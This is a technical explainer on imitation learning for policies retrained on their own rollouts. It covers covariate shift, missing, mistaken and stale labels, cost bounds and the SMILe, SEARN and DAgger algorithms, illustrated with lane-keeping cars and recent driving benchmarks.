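# Retraining a policy on data from its own rollouts: distribution shift, label error and remedies

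## The retraining loop and what can go wrong with its labels

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state of its environment. Engineers often train policies in rounds. They run the current policy, label what it did, train the next policy on those labels, and repeat. This method is used for self-driving cars, robot arms and language models. The labels are its weak point, because each new policy behaves a little differently from the last and so reaches states that the existing labels may not cover or may describe wrongly.

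A policy for keeping a car in its lane, for example, takes in a state and returns an action. The state is the car's situation at one instant: its distance from the centre of the lane, its heading, its speed and the bend ahead. The action is a steering angle, which moves the car into its next state. A rollout is one recorded run of the policy, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes as a sequence of states and actions: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The number of steps in a rollout is its horizon, T. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a simulated car that picks an action 20 times a second, so one minute of driving has a horizon of 1,200 steps.

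Each round of the loop has four steps:

1. Collect. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Label. Attach a training signal to each recorded state, such as the steering angle an expert would have chosen there.
3. Train. Fit the next policy to the labels.
4. Deploy. Put the new policy in control of the car, where its rollouts supply the states for the next round.

In the first round, an expert usually controls the system because there is no policy worth running yet. In later rounds, the labeller may be a person, a planning program, or another trained network that scores what the policy did. The best-known version of this loop is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In DAgger, an expert labels the states the learner visits, and each new policy trains on the data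 from all rounds so far.

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retrained openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance model that keeps its lane but cannot turn at junctions. The team first trained it on logs of human driving, then ran five rounds in a simulator built from real streets. In each round, a program with access to the map labelled the states the car reached with a path back to the proper line. After training on the human logs alone, the policy scored zero in 91 of 433 test scenes, meaning that it caused a collision, left the road or strayed from its route. After the five rounds, it scored zero in 35. Steering failures fell from 56 scenes to 16, but front collisions stayed at 15 because the map program never gave the policy a label for braking. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and the last round added nothing measurable. The team chose its recipe on these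 same scenes, so the totals probably make the policy look slightly better than it is.

### Why the policy chooses its own inputs

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. This is reasonable for a photograph classifier, because a mistake on one picture does not affect which picture comes next. But when a driving policy makes a steering mistake that puts the car 20 centimetres further left, the camera image changes, and the policy has to act on an input that its own error produced.

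Ross and his co-authors define the state distribution d_π of a policy π as the probability of each state at a given time step, when π has been acting since the start, averaged over all T steps. It is how often the policy visits each state. For a careful human driver, d_π is concentrated near the centre of the lane, while for a clumsy learner it is more spread out.

Plain imitation, also called behavioural cloning, looks for the policy with the lowest average error over the expert's state distribution. The aim, however, is a policy π with a low average error over its own state distribution, d_π. Nobody can optimise that error directly, because d_π is unknown until someone runs π, and it changes whenever π changes. Ross and colleagues point out that this dependence on π makes the optimisation problem non-convex, and therefore hard to solve reliably, even when the error in each state is a convex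 function of the policy.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the correct label for each input unchanged. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, apply the term to imitation learning, where the learner trains on the expert's demonstrations but must perform in the situations it reaches in its own attempts. For example, the right steering angle for a car one metre left of centre is the same whoever is driving, but the learner has no examples of it.

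The first small error can have many causes. Santana lists a network too small to copy the expert, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, delays in the controls and demonstrators who overshoot turns. Whether the error leads to more errors matters more than its cause. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a car learning when to brake. In the demonstrations, the previous action predicts the current one almost all the time, since a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the learner comes to rely on the previous action. When it brakes by mistake on the road, that action becomes part of its next input, and it keeps braking.

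Measurements on current driving models show the same gap. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of junction turns by an overlapping team, placed a released model called garage in positions that a human driver had passed through. Garage's plan strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2–3% of the frames inside a junction. When garage planned from positions that its own driving had reached, the figure was 12%. Four models planned 86–95% of turns successfully from recorded human positions. Six models, including those four, passed 36% of turns on average when they had to drive them, even under a looser pass rule. Part of that fall must come from unfamiliar simulators, since models generally did better on the benchmark their developers had used. This makes the wider results harder to interpret than the comparison within garage.

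A small error can be enough to make a policy fail. In *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction, and three models then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had passed without the rotation. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect.

### ALVINN and the road back

The problem has been known almost since the start of learned driving. In 1988, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* presented a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network learned from 1,200 artificial images that showed the road from many positions and angles. Pomerleau was considering a simpler method, training on data from a human driver on a real road, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need examples of returning to the centre after a mistake.

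*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, by Pomerleau, explains the problem with training a network only on a person's driving. The person steers down the middle of the road, so the network never sees the vehicle out of position. When the network drives, it will sooner or later drift, and it will have no example of how to recover. Pomerleau's network, ALVINN, is the standard historical example of covariate shift for this reason, although he described the problem in order to fix it. His software turned each camera image into 14 more, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, so that the van appeared to be out of place. A simple steering model labelled each copy with the angle that would bring the van to the point the driver had been heading for. After about five minutes of watching a person drive, the network could steer the van at up to 20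 miles per hour.

Pomerleau's later account, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, uses only sideways shifts, seven to each side in steps of 25 centimetres. Either way, the repair is possible for a road-following van only because someone can guess which unfamiliar states the policy will reach and can work out the right labels from geometry, without anyone having driven through those states.

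Modern evidence on this kind of repair is mixed. In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues trained partly on human frames seen from a disturbed position, much as Pomerleau did. Removing those frames lowered the score, even though all the policy's own rollouts remained. The *LaWanle* experiments tested whether extra recovery examples help a policy that has already trained on its own states. With the extra examples, the policy survived 23 of 27 deviations that the experimenters injected, against 14 for a control policy that trained equally long without them, but the turns it drove undisturbed did not improve. Disturbances that an engineer invents apparently do not fully substitute for the ones a policy gets itself into.

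Not every policy trained by imitation drifts off course. Kieto reports that a simulated car trained on about 3.3 hours of demonstrations, with no later rounds, drove for hours without a collision. The car was alone on the road and received lane positions from the simulator's own map, and Kieto presents the result as an observation, not a controlled measurement. The demonstrations also began slightly off-centre, which gave the learner a little practice in correcting itself. Spencer and colleagues explain more generally that if the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly and there is enough data, its error can fall to nearly zero, leaving little to compound. They found that the usual imitation benchmarks of the time were easy in this sense. The shift becomes a serious problem when some error is unavoidable and the expert never visits the states to which that error leads.

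### Missing, mistaken and stale labels

The labels can matter as much as the states. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares two training runs of a game-playing policy that used the same 500 games and the same number of updates but different labels. Labels that took account of where each action would lead raised the policy's success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%. Labels from a majority vote among the policy's own proposals left it almost unchanged at 56.9%.

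 In a retraining loop, labels go wrong in three distinct ways, and each needs a different repair.

The data can lack labels for the states that the current policy visits most, even if every label it does contain is correct. The lane-keeping car, for example, has thousands of correct steering angles for the middle of the lane and none for the edge. More data from the old policy will not fill the gap. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) compares two ways of collecting 1,800 rollouts: all of them from a frozen first policy, or 300 in each of six rounds with retraining in between. The frozen policy kept producing the same range of behaviour, and none of its successful rollouts was as smooth as the median rollout of the last round. The remedy is to label the states that the current policy reaches, but gaps can remain. In *Lao Siji*, for example,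 the map program gives no target path when the car is more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off its line.

Labels can also be mistaken, because the labeller is itself a trained model and errs on inputs unlike those it learned from. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a labeller gives the wrong label in 4% of familiar states and 30% of unfamiliar ones. The first policy spends 5% of its time in unfamiliar states, and the second policy 40%. The label error on each policy's states is then:

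- first policy: 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%
- second policy: 0.60 × 4% + 0.40 × 30% = 14.4%

The labeller has not changed, but its error has nearly tripled, from 5.3% to 14.4%, because the second policy visits more of the unfamiliar states where the labeller was always weak. These states account for 28% of the wrong labels in the first round and 83% in the second. An engineer who keeps checking the labeller on states saved from the first round will still measure 5.3%, so a figure for label error means little unless it is reported with the policy whose states it covers. Collecting more labels from the same labeller would not help, since 14.4% of the new ones would also be wrong.

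This is a familiar worry with reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that learns from the first policy's outputs and then has to score a policy that moves steadily away from them. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), advises engineers to watch for answers with unusually high scores and weak independent support. But the arithmetic above depends on the gap between 4% and 30%, and the problem would not arise with a labeller that was equally accurate on unfamiliar inputs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a result close to this: over 100 training steps, its reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign of inflation as the answers changed. This was a short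 run with a small model, on questions that have an answer key, so it shows that the error need not grow but provides little evidence of how often it does.

Finally, a label can be stale, meaning it was correct when someone made it but is now false for the same state. This happens when the label depends on the policy as well as the state. The usual case is a value, which Osa and colleagues define as the expected reward from a state when a given policy acts from there on. Suppose the first policy recovers from the edge of the lane three times in ten, and a later one nine times in ten. A label of 0.3 for that state was accurate for the first policy but is wrong for the later one, even though the road and the car's position are the same.

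Labels for single reasoning steps can go stale in the same way. A common method has a language model complete a partial solution several times and labels the latest step by how often the final answer is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that this label depends on what the model does afterwards as well as on whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a good label if the model later catches its own mistake, and a correct step gets a bad one if the later reasoning fails. So the labels for the same steps will change as the model gets better at catching mistakes.

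Missing and mistaken labels both result from covariate shift, in which the correct label for each state does not change. Labels become stale when a change in the policy changes the correct label. This difference determines which labels an engineer can safely keep. An expert's steering angle for the edge of the lane is as good in the tenth round as in the first, so such labels can be kept from round to round. A value label needs recomputing when the policy changes, even for states that the data already cover. Some systems need both new labels and recomputed ones. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* notes that an improving policy reaches new states and proposes new actions, so the models that label its choices have to be updated along with it.

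## Estimating what a change of state distribution will cost

The harm from covariate shift depends on how often the new policy acts wrongly and how much damage each wrong action does. Theorists usually assume the labeller is always right, so missing labels are the only fault in the data. Ross and colleagues give each step a cost between 0 and 1, so a rollout of T steps costs at most T. J(π) is the expected total cost of a rollout under policy π, and π* is the expert. A mistake is any action that differs from the one the expert would take in the same state, and ε is the share of steps on which the learner makes a mistake. The bound on the learner's extra cost depends on whether ε is measured on the states the expert visits or the states the learner visits.

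### Error rates from the expert's states

Suppose an engineer tests the learner on states from the expert's rollouts and finds an error rate of ε. Over T steps the expected number of mistakes is Tε, so the chance of making at least one is no higher than Tε. Until its first mistake, the learner does what the expert would do and passes through the same states. After that, the test gives no information about it, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step. The extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T:

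J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10. Suppose the lane-keeping car has a 0.001 chance of leaving the road at each step, never gets back, and incurs a cost of 1 at every step from the mistake onwards. The chance that it is off the road at step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Summed over 100 steps, this gives an expected cost of about 4.9, roughly half the bound, because a typical mistake comes halfway through the rollout. Lecture notes by Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, give the general approximation εT(T − 1)/2, which is 4.95 here.

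The other half of the bound accounts for early mistakes. Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, describes a learner that errs on the first step with probability Tε and never errs again on the expert's path. With the same values, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, it fails at the start of one rollout in ten. Its average error rate on the expert's states is still 0.001, but each failure ruins the remaining 99 steps, for an expected cost of 9.9. One policy can therefore cost twice as much as another with the same average error, so it is useful to record errors by time step.

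The bound becomes useless when Tε is greater than 1, because T²ε then exceeds T, the maximum cost of a rollout. For a one-minute drive by Kieto's simulated car, Tε reaches 1 at a rate of one mistake in 1,200 steps.

### Error rates from the learner's own states

The engineer can get a better bound by measuring ε on the states that the learner itself reaches. This bound also requires u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, which theorists call recoverability. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker on a flat field, where a bad step does almost no harm, with one on a narrow ridge, where the same step may be fatal.

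Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost from state s when the next action is a and the expert acts from then on. The number u satisfies Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)) ≤ u for every action a in every state the learner can reach. Ross and colleagues prove their bound by handing control to the expert one step later each time. Let π₁:ₜ be a policy in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest.

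1. With t = 0 the expert does everything, and with t = T the learner does. The gap J(π) − J(π*) is therefore the sum of T small differences, J(π₁:ₜ) − J(π₁:ₜ₋₁), because the terms in between cancel.
2. In each difference, the learner controls both rollouts up to step t − 1, so both reach step t with the same distribution of states. At step t, one takes the learner's action and the other takes the expert's. The expert finishes both.
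3. The difference is thus the average of Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π*(s)) over the states the learner reaches at step t. It is zero where the two agree and at most u where they disagree, so the average is at most u times the learner's error rate at that step.
4. Adding up the T steps gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

If step 3 keeps the average and does not replace it with its maximum, the result is an exact equation, the performance difference lemma:

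J(π) − J(π*) = the sum over t of the average of Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π*(s)), over the learner's states at step t

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, credit the lemma to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). The lemma also holds with the expert and learner exchanged, so that the average is over the expert's states and the learner acts afterwards. Janson derives the T²ε bound from this version. One wrong action can then lead to a loss of up to T, because the learner has to recover from it and its training data may contain no recoveries.

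If each mistake has a cost of 1 and the car undoes it at once, u is 1 and the expected cost for T = 100 and ε = 0.001 is 0.1, compared with 4.9 for the car that never gets back. If one mistake can add 100 to the total cost even with the expert in control, u is 100 and the bound returns to 10. Ross and colleagues say that u stays small when the expert can return within a few steps to the states it would normally have been in.

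These comparisons hold ε fixed, but in practice the learner's error rate differs between the expert's states and its own. Suppose the learner errs in 0.1% of the expert's states and 4.9% of its own, because it does not know how to put a stray car back on the road, which an expert could do in one step. With u = 1, the uTε bound gives 4.9, which is the true cost. Labels for the roadside states could reduce this to about 0.1. If nobody could put the car back, those labels would not help, and the only remedy would be fewer first mistakes. The garage driving model showed a similar gap in its junction tests, where it strayed several times as often when starting from its own positions as when starting from the human's.

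### Measuring u

Demonstrations do not reveal u, which depends on what follows actions the expert did not take. An engineer with a simulator that can restore a saved state can measure it directly from the definition:

1. Run the learner, stop at a step chosen at random from 1 to T, and save the state.
2. Let the expert finish the rollout from there, and record the cost.
3. Restore the state, let the learner take one action, then let the expert finish, and record the cost again.
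4. Subtract the first cost from the second, and repeat from many saved states.

By the lemma, the average difference multiplied by T estimates the learner's whole gap to the expert. The largest difference estimates u, but it will usually be too low, partly because the learner may not try the worst actions during the test, so the engineer should also substitute deliberately bad ones in step 3. The test may also miss rare dangerous states. If one state in a thousand is next to a cliff, a test from 200 saved states has an 82% chance of missing every such state, and it takes about 3,000 saved states to cut that chance to 5%. When the simulator is random, each saved state also needs several repeats, or the largest difference may be due to chance.

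Nobody can restore a saved state on a real road. The nearest substitute is the cost that accumulates between a person taking control and the car returning to its course, but this leaves out every mistake the person failed to notice. Tests that push a policy off course and let it continue alone, as in the *LaWanle* experiments, don't measure u because they show how well the learner recovers, not how well the expert would.

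### Plain imitation without the penalty for long rollouts

The T²ε bound takes ε as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how large the gap would be after training on n expert rollouts, and found that plain imitation can do much better than the bound suggests. Their learner minimises log loss, the usual objective for language models. The penalty is log(1/p) when the policy gives the expert's action probability p. Over a rollout, these penalties add up to log(1/P), where P is the probability of the whole action sequence, so the learner chooses the policy that makes the recorded rollouts most likely.

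For a deterministic expert, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

gap to the expert ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from and R is the largest total reward a rollout can earn. The horizon does not appear. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 140R/n, so 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most a tenth of R whether each lasts 100 steps or 10,000. The older analysis has an additional factor of T.

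Foster and colleagues get the improvement by counting the rollouts in which learner and expert disagree at least once. The chance of such a rollout is the same whichever of them is in control, because both visit the same states until the first disagreement, so moving from the expert's states to the learner's adds no error. A rollout with a disagreement can lose at most R. The T²ε argument estimates the same chance by multiplying an average error rate by T, which overstates it when a few rollouts contain most of the mistakes.

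The result requires that the learner's class contain the expert's policy (realizability) and that the same parameters be used at every time step, as they are in nearly all neural policies. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with T, and interactive training again improves the guarantee by replacing R with u. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the gap still grows in proportion to the horizon. If the expert's policy is stochastic, the gap shrinks only as 1/√n, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows with T² when every step carries reward.

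Under these conditions, there is at least one class of policies for which interaction cannot improve the guarantee. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and u = 1 in which every algorithm, interactive or not, has an expected gap of at least a constant times T/n.

Their experiments mostly agree. With total reward held to the same scale, the gap did not grow with rollout length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex expert. But in every experiment the learner had the same network design as the expert, which guaranteed realizability. Realizability is not guaranteed when, for example, a robot copies a person who can see more than its cameras do. If the best available policy still errs at a rate ε₀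 on the expert's states, Foster and colleagues' bound for ordinary error-count training includes a term RTε₀, which no number of demonstrations removes. When R = T, this term is T²ε₀, so the bound is again quadratic in T.

### Continuous actions

Steering angles and motor commands are real numbers, which a learner almost never reproduces exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give an example in which n noiseless samples are enough to learn a function to within about 1/n, yet the expected rate at which outputs fail to match exactly is still 1. With ε = 1, the T²ε bound holds but is uninformative, as is any guarantee that relies on the chance of an exact match. Engineers have to measure the distance between actions instead, and even a small distance can grow during a rollout.

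Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly, both without control and under the expert's control. The learner can imitate the expert closely on the expert's states. But if its policy is smooth and deterministic, its worst-case error when it takes control is larger by a factor that grows as 1.05ᵀ, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. If the system can be unstable without control, the factor grows as 2ᵀ, and no method that learns only from expert rollouts can avoid this growth.

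The demonstrations fit two different systems, and the right correction for one is wrong for the other. In a simplified version, the state is a single number x, the distance off course. Each step multiplies x by 1.1 in one system and by −1.1 in the other, then adds the learner's correction. The expert stays at x = 0, so the learner cannot tell the sign from the expert's data. A correction of −1.1x cancels the error completely if the sign is positive, but multiplies it by −2.2 at every step if the sign is negative. Here u is small because an expert who knew the sign would recover immediately, but the learner has to recover without knowing it.

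When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a version of their stable problem, plain imitation performed worse in rollouts even as its validation loss fell. Over long rollouts, random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system settles by itself unless it is steered wrongly. Their theorem shows that low error on held-out demonstrations does not guarantee that a policy with continuous actions will perform well in rollouts. However, the problem was built to be hard, and the theorem does not imply that ordinary robots behave this way. They also prove that plain imitation works when the expert's data are spread widely enough around its path.

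In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, later found remedies that need no repeated labelling. They treat stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. If the system is stable without control, the learner can predict a short sequence of actions and carry it out before observing the state again. Errors then have time to die away between corrections, so they no longer grow exponentially. If the system is unstable, the data must change. When the system and the policies are smooth, it is enough to add noise to the expert's movements in some demonstrations while recording the actions the expert intended. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, a single round of noisy demonstrations performed about as well as the iterative methods they tested.

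### When interaction provably helps

Foster and colleagues describe a case in which plain imitation is about as good as any method can be. Most newer results in favour of interaction come from settings that change one of the assumptions behind that case.

The easiest of Foster and colleagues' assumptions to change is that labels are counted in whole rollouts, since a person may be willing to label a single state. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse an algorithm that runs the current policy, asks for one label at a random state, updates the policy and starts again. After N labels, its gap is at most about uT log|Π|/N. If an interactive label costs C times as much as a label in an ordinary demonstration, this guarantee is better than the one for plain imitation when C is well below R/u. With T = 100, a reward of up to 1 per step and u = 1, an interactive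 label could cost tens of times as much as an ordinary one and still be worth buying. With u = 50, it would have to cost less than twice as much. In tests on four simulated robots, the interactive learner matched or beat plain imitation on several tasks with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier ones.

Interaction helps more when the expert is noisy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suppose that the expert takes a corrupted action with probability η at each step and that the learner should match the uncorrupted expert. Offline, the number of demonstrations the learner needs grows exponentially with the horizon. At η = 0.2, only about one rollout in five billion gets through 100 steps without a corrupted action, so the data contain almost nothing about the later states of a clean run. An interactive learner can follow its own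 path and ask the expert about each state it reaches, and four in five of the answers are still uncorrupted. The number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with the horizon. The main theorem assumes that the learner knows how the corruption works, but a further result removes this assumption for deterministic experts if the noise is limited. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, interactive training did much better than plain imitation with a noisy teacher and about equally well with a clean one.

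Realizability also matters because interaction can help when the expert's policy is too complicated to copy. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule but its second is easy to learn. An offline learner has to copy the first action well, while an interactive one can get it wrong and learn how to correct it. Viano and colleagues generalize this idea to learners that can represent the expert's values but not its policy. Their interactive algorithm, OVI, learns which actions are worth as much as the expert's instead of trying to copy every choice. They also prove that no offline method can do this efficiently in general, even with two steps and only two candidate value functions.

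In the experiments, the expert network had 64 units per layer and the learners had between 2 and 64. With 64 units, plain imitation and DAgger both did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the learner shrank, and OVI held up best. DAgger is also interactive, so interaction alone was not enough. OVI's guarantee scales worse with the horizon than those for plain imitation and DAgger, so its advantage comes from what a small network has to represent.

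Plain imitation also requires the expert's actions. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that a learner given only features of the expert's behaviour, without its actions, cannot learn offline and has to try actions in the environment.

Feedback on the learner's own states can still be unreliable. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that learn from several teachers, counting the student's starting model as one of them. Under the usual objectives, training on the teachers' answers leads towards the ordinary average of their probabilities, while training on the student's own answers leads towards a geometric average, in which one badly mistaken teacher can almost eliminate the right answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and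 one teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.0001. The ordinary average is 0.45, but the geometric average, rescaled so that the two answers add up to 1, is about 0.03.

Long answers add a further risk, because a geometric average loses probability wherever the teachers' predictions differ. If the predictions differ slightly on every word after a correct opening but match after a wrong one, the lost probability adds up until the student gives the wrong opening a higher probability. The uTε bound does not cover this failure, since it assumes that every label on the learner's states is right.

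## Having an expert label the states the learner visits

Under the uTε bound, any policy that makes few mistakes in the states it visits has little extra cost, but the bound doesn't show how to find such a policy. Three algorithms from 2010 and 2011 find one by letting the learner act while an expert supplies the action the learner should have taken.

### Forward training

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proposed training a separate policy for each time step, in order. This is called forward training:

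1. The expert labels a sample of starting states, and the engineer fits policy π₁ to those labels.
2. The engineer runs π₁ for one step, the expert labels the states it leads to, and the engineer fits π₂.
3. The engineer runs π₁ and then π₂, the expert labels the states at step 3, and so on up to step T.

The states at step t depend only on the policies for earlier steps, which no longer change. Each policy therefore trains on the distribution of states it will meet in use. If π₁ sometimes puts the car 20 centimetres too far left, the training data for π₂ include that position, labelled with the expert's correction. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a draft textbook chapter, explains that later policies learn to recover from earlier errors by copying the expert's recoveries, so the errors stop compounding.

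The drawback of forward training is that it needs a separate policy for every time step, so one minute of driving by Kieto's simulated car would need 1,200 networks, trained one after another. The engineer could not stop halfway, because the later steps would have no policy. The networks also share nothing, so the network for step 41 has to learn how to handle the left edge of the lane even if the network for step 40 already can. Ross and colleagues conclude that forward training is unusable for most real applications.

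### SMILe and SEARN

Ross and Bagnell's other proposal, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), uses the same policy at every time step and changes it a little in each round. The idea comes from SEARN, an algorithm that Daumé III, Langford and Marcu designed for language-processing tasks such as labelling each word in a sentence with its part of speech (*Search-based Structured Prediction*, 2009). A program that labels words from left to right uses its earlier labels as inputs for later ones, so its mistakes change its own inputs, much as steering mistakes do for a policy that drives a car.

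SEARN starts from a policy that reads the right answers from the training data. In each round, it runs the current policy on every training sentence. At each word, it tries every possible label, lets the current policy finish the sentence, and records the resulting loss. It trains a classifier on these losses, then forms a new policy that, at each decision, uses the classifier with probability β and the old policy otherwise. When training ends, it removes the policy that reads the answers from the mixture. A small β keeps the state distribution almost the same from one round to the next, so the new classifier works on states close to those it trained on, but it also makes progress slow. According to *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009), SEARN's guarantee holds for β = 1/T³ and up to 2T³ ln T rounds, which is about 9 million when T, the number of decisions in a sequence,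 is 100. In practice, people use a much larger β.

SMILe applies this mixing to imitation, with the expert's actions as labels. Let π₀ be the expert and ρₙ the policy trained in round n to copy the expert on the states that the previous mixture πₙ₋₁ visits. The update is

πₙ = πₙ₋₁ + α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹(ρₙ − π₀)

This moves a share α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ of the decisions from the expert to the new policy. After n rounds, the expert makes a share (1 − α)ⁿ of them. At the end, the engineer removes the expert and rescales the other shares to add up to 1. Ross and Bagnell proved a guarantee that is nearly linear in T, with α of order 1/T² and on the order of T² log T rounds. For T = 100, that is roughly 46,000 rounds, ignoring the unknown constants.

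The mixture keeps all its old policies, including the bad ones. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, ρ₁ makes 11% of the decisions and ρ₂₀ only 1.5%, even though ρ₁ is plain imitation, trained only on states the expert visited. A driving policy that acts five times a second would use ρ₁ about once every two seconds. Ross and colleagues warn that such a controller may be unstable.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, mixes the data instead of the policies. It has seven steps:

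1. Start with an empty dataset, D.
2. Choose any policy as π₁.
3. In round i, run πᵢ and record the states it visits. The expert may take some of the actions in early rounds. In the simplest version, the expert takes all of them in round 1 and none afterwards.
4. For every recorded state s, ask the expert for the right action, π*(s), and store the pair.
5. Add the new pairs to D and keep all the old ones.
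6. Train πᵢ₊₁ on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, test all the policies and return the best.

Step 4 distinguishes the method from watching an expert drive, because the learner steers the car and the expert's steering is only recorded as a label. When the learner drifts towards the kerb, the expert's "steer right" goes into the dataset but nobody carries it out, so the car may drift further and provide examples of worse positions too. Step 6 avoids the main weakness of SMILe by producing a single policy that need not choose at random.

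### Regret and the proof

The guarantee for DAgger comes from online learning, the study of learners that must choose before seeing each new set of data. In each round, the learner chooses a policy, then sees a loss function that assigns a loss to every policy it could have chosen. The loss functions can change in any way between rounds, even to the learner's disadvantage. Average regret is the learner's average loss minus the average loss of the single policy that, in hindsight, would have been best to use in every round. If the learner's policies have an average error of 5% over 20 rounds, and the best fixed policy would have had 3% on the same data, the average regret is 2 percentage points. A no-regret algorithm has an average regret, γ_N, that goes to zero as the number of rounds N grows.

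One simple strategy, called follow-the-leader, is to choose in each round the policy with the lowest total loss over all past rounds. This is the same as step 6 of DAgger, because that policy best fits the pooled dataset.

Ross and colleagues define the loss function for round i, written ℓᵢ(π), as the average loss of policy π on the states that πᵢ visits. With that choice, ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is the loss of πᵢ on its own states, which is the quantity that nobody could minimise directly. The proof for the simplest version is then short:

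1. The lowest of N numbers is never above their average. So at least one of the N policies has a loss on its own states no higher than the average of ℓ₁(π₁), ℓ₂(π₂), ..., ℓ_N(π_N).
2. By the definition of regret, that average equals γ_N plus the average loss of the best fixed policy on the same N datasets.
3. Call the best fixed policy's average loss ε_N. Then

lowest loss of any πᵢ on its own states ≤ ε_N + γ_N

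The expert's control of the first round adds a further term that shrinks as 1/N. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola, γ_N also shrinks as 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors. Over a rollout of T steps, regret contributes Tγ_N to the total, so N has to be about T to keep this contribution constant. If one mistake can cost up to u, N has to be about uT, and the result is

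J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

For T = 100 and u = 1, this is about a hundred rounds, again ignoring constants, compared with tens of thousands for SMILe. This figure assumes unlimited rollouts in each round. With only a few per round, the basic proof requires on the order of T² rounds, although Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could reduce this to about T.

The theorem guarantees that at least one policy in the sequence is good, but not necessarily the last. If the average error over 20 rounds is 2%, at least one policy must have an error of 2% or less, but the twentieth could have an error of 40% if the other nineteen were perfect. Ross and colleagues say the engineer can either measure each policy on its own rollouts and keep the best, or choose one of the N policies at random at the start of every rollout, which achieves the average error. *An Invitation to Imitation*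 adds that the final policy is often good enough in practice.

Strong convexity is needed because follow-the-leader can otherwise swing back and forth. Suppose there are only two policies, A and B, and each makes a mistake in every state it visits but in none that the other visits. After the learner runs A, B has no errors on the collected data, so the learner switches to B. Running B adds data on which A has no errors, so the learner returns to A once the totals are level, and the cycle repeats. The policies it runs are wrong 100% of the time, while either one would have averaged 50% on the pooled data, so the regret stays at 50 percentage points. With a strongly convex loss and n rounds of data, one more round shifts the best fit by at most order 1/n, so the policy and the states it visits settle down. Neural networks do not satisfy the strong convexity condition. *An Invitation to Imitation*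 notes that formal results exist only for simpler learners, such as linear predictors and kernel machines, but that the method works remarkably well without them.

The other requirement is that ε_N be small, meaning that a single policy can fit the expert's labels on all the states collected. If no policy can, the training error on the pooled data will be high, so an engineer can detect the problem. If the training error is low over many rounds and the learner is no-regret, the engineer can infer that one of the policies performs well on the states it visits. Plain imitation doesn't allow this inference, because its training error is measured on the expert's states.

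### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task, running 20 rounds with a linear learner on each. The training objectives were strongly convex, as the theorem requires.

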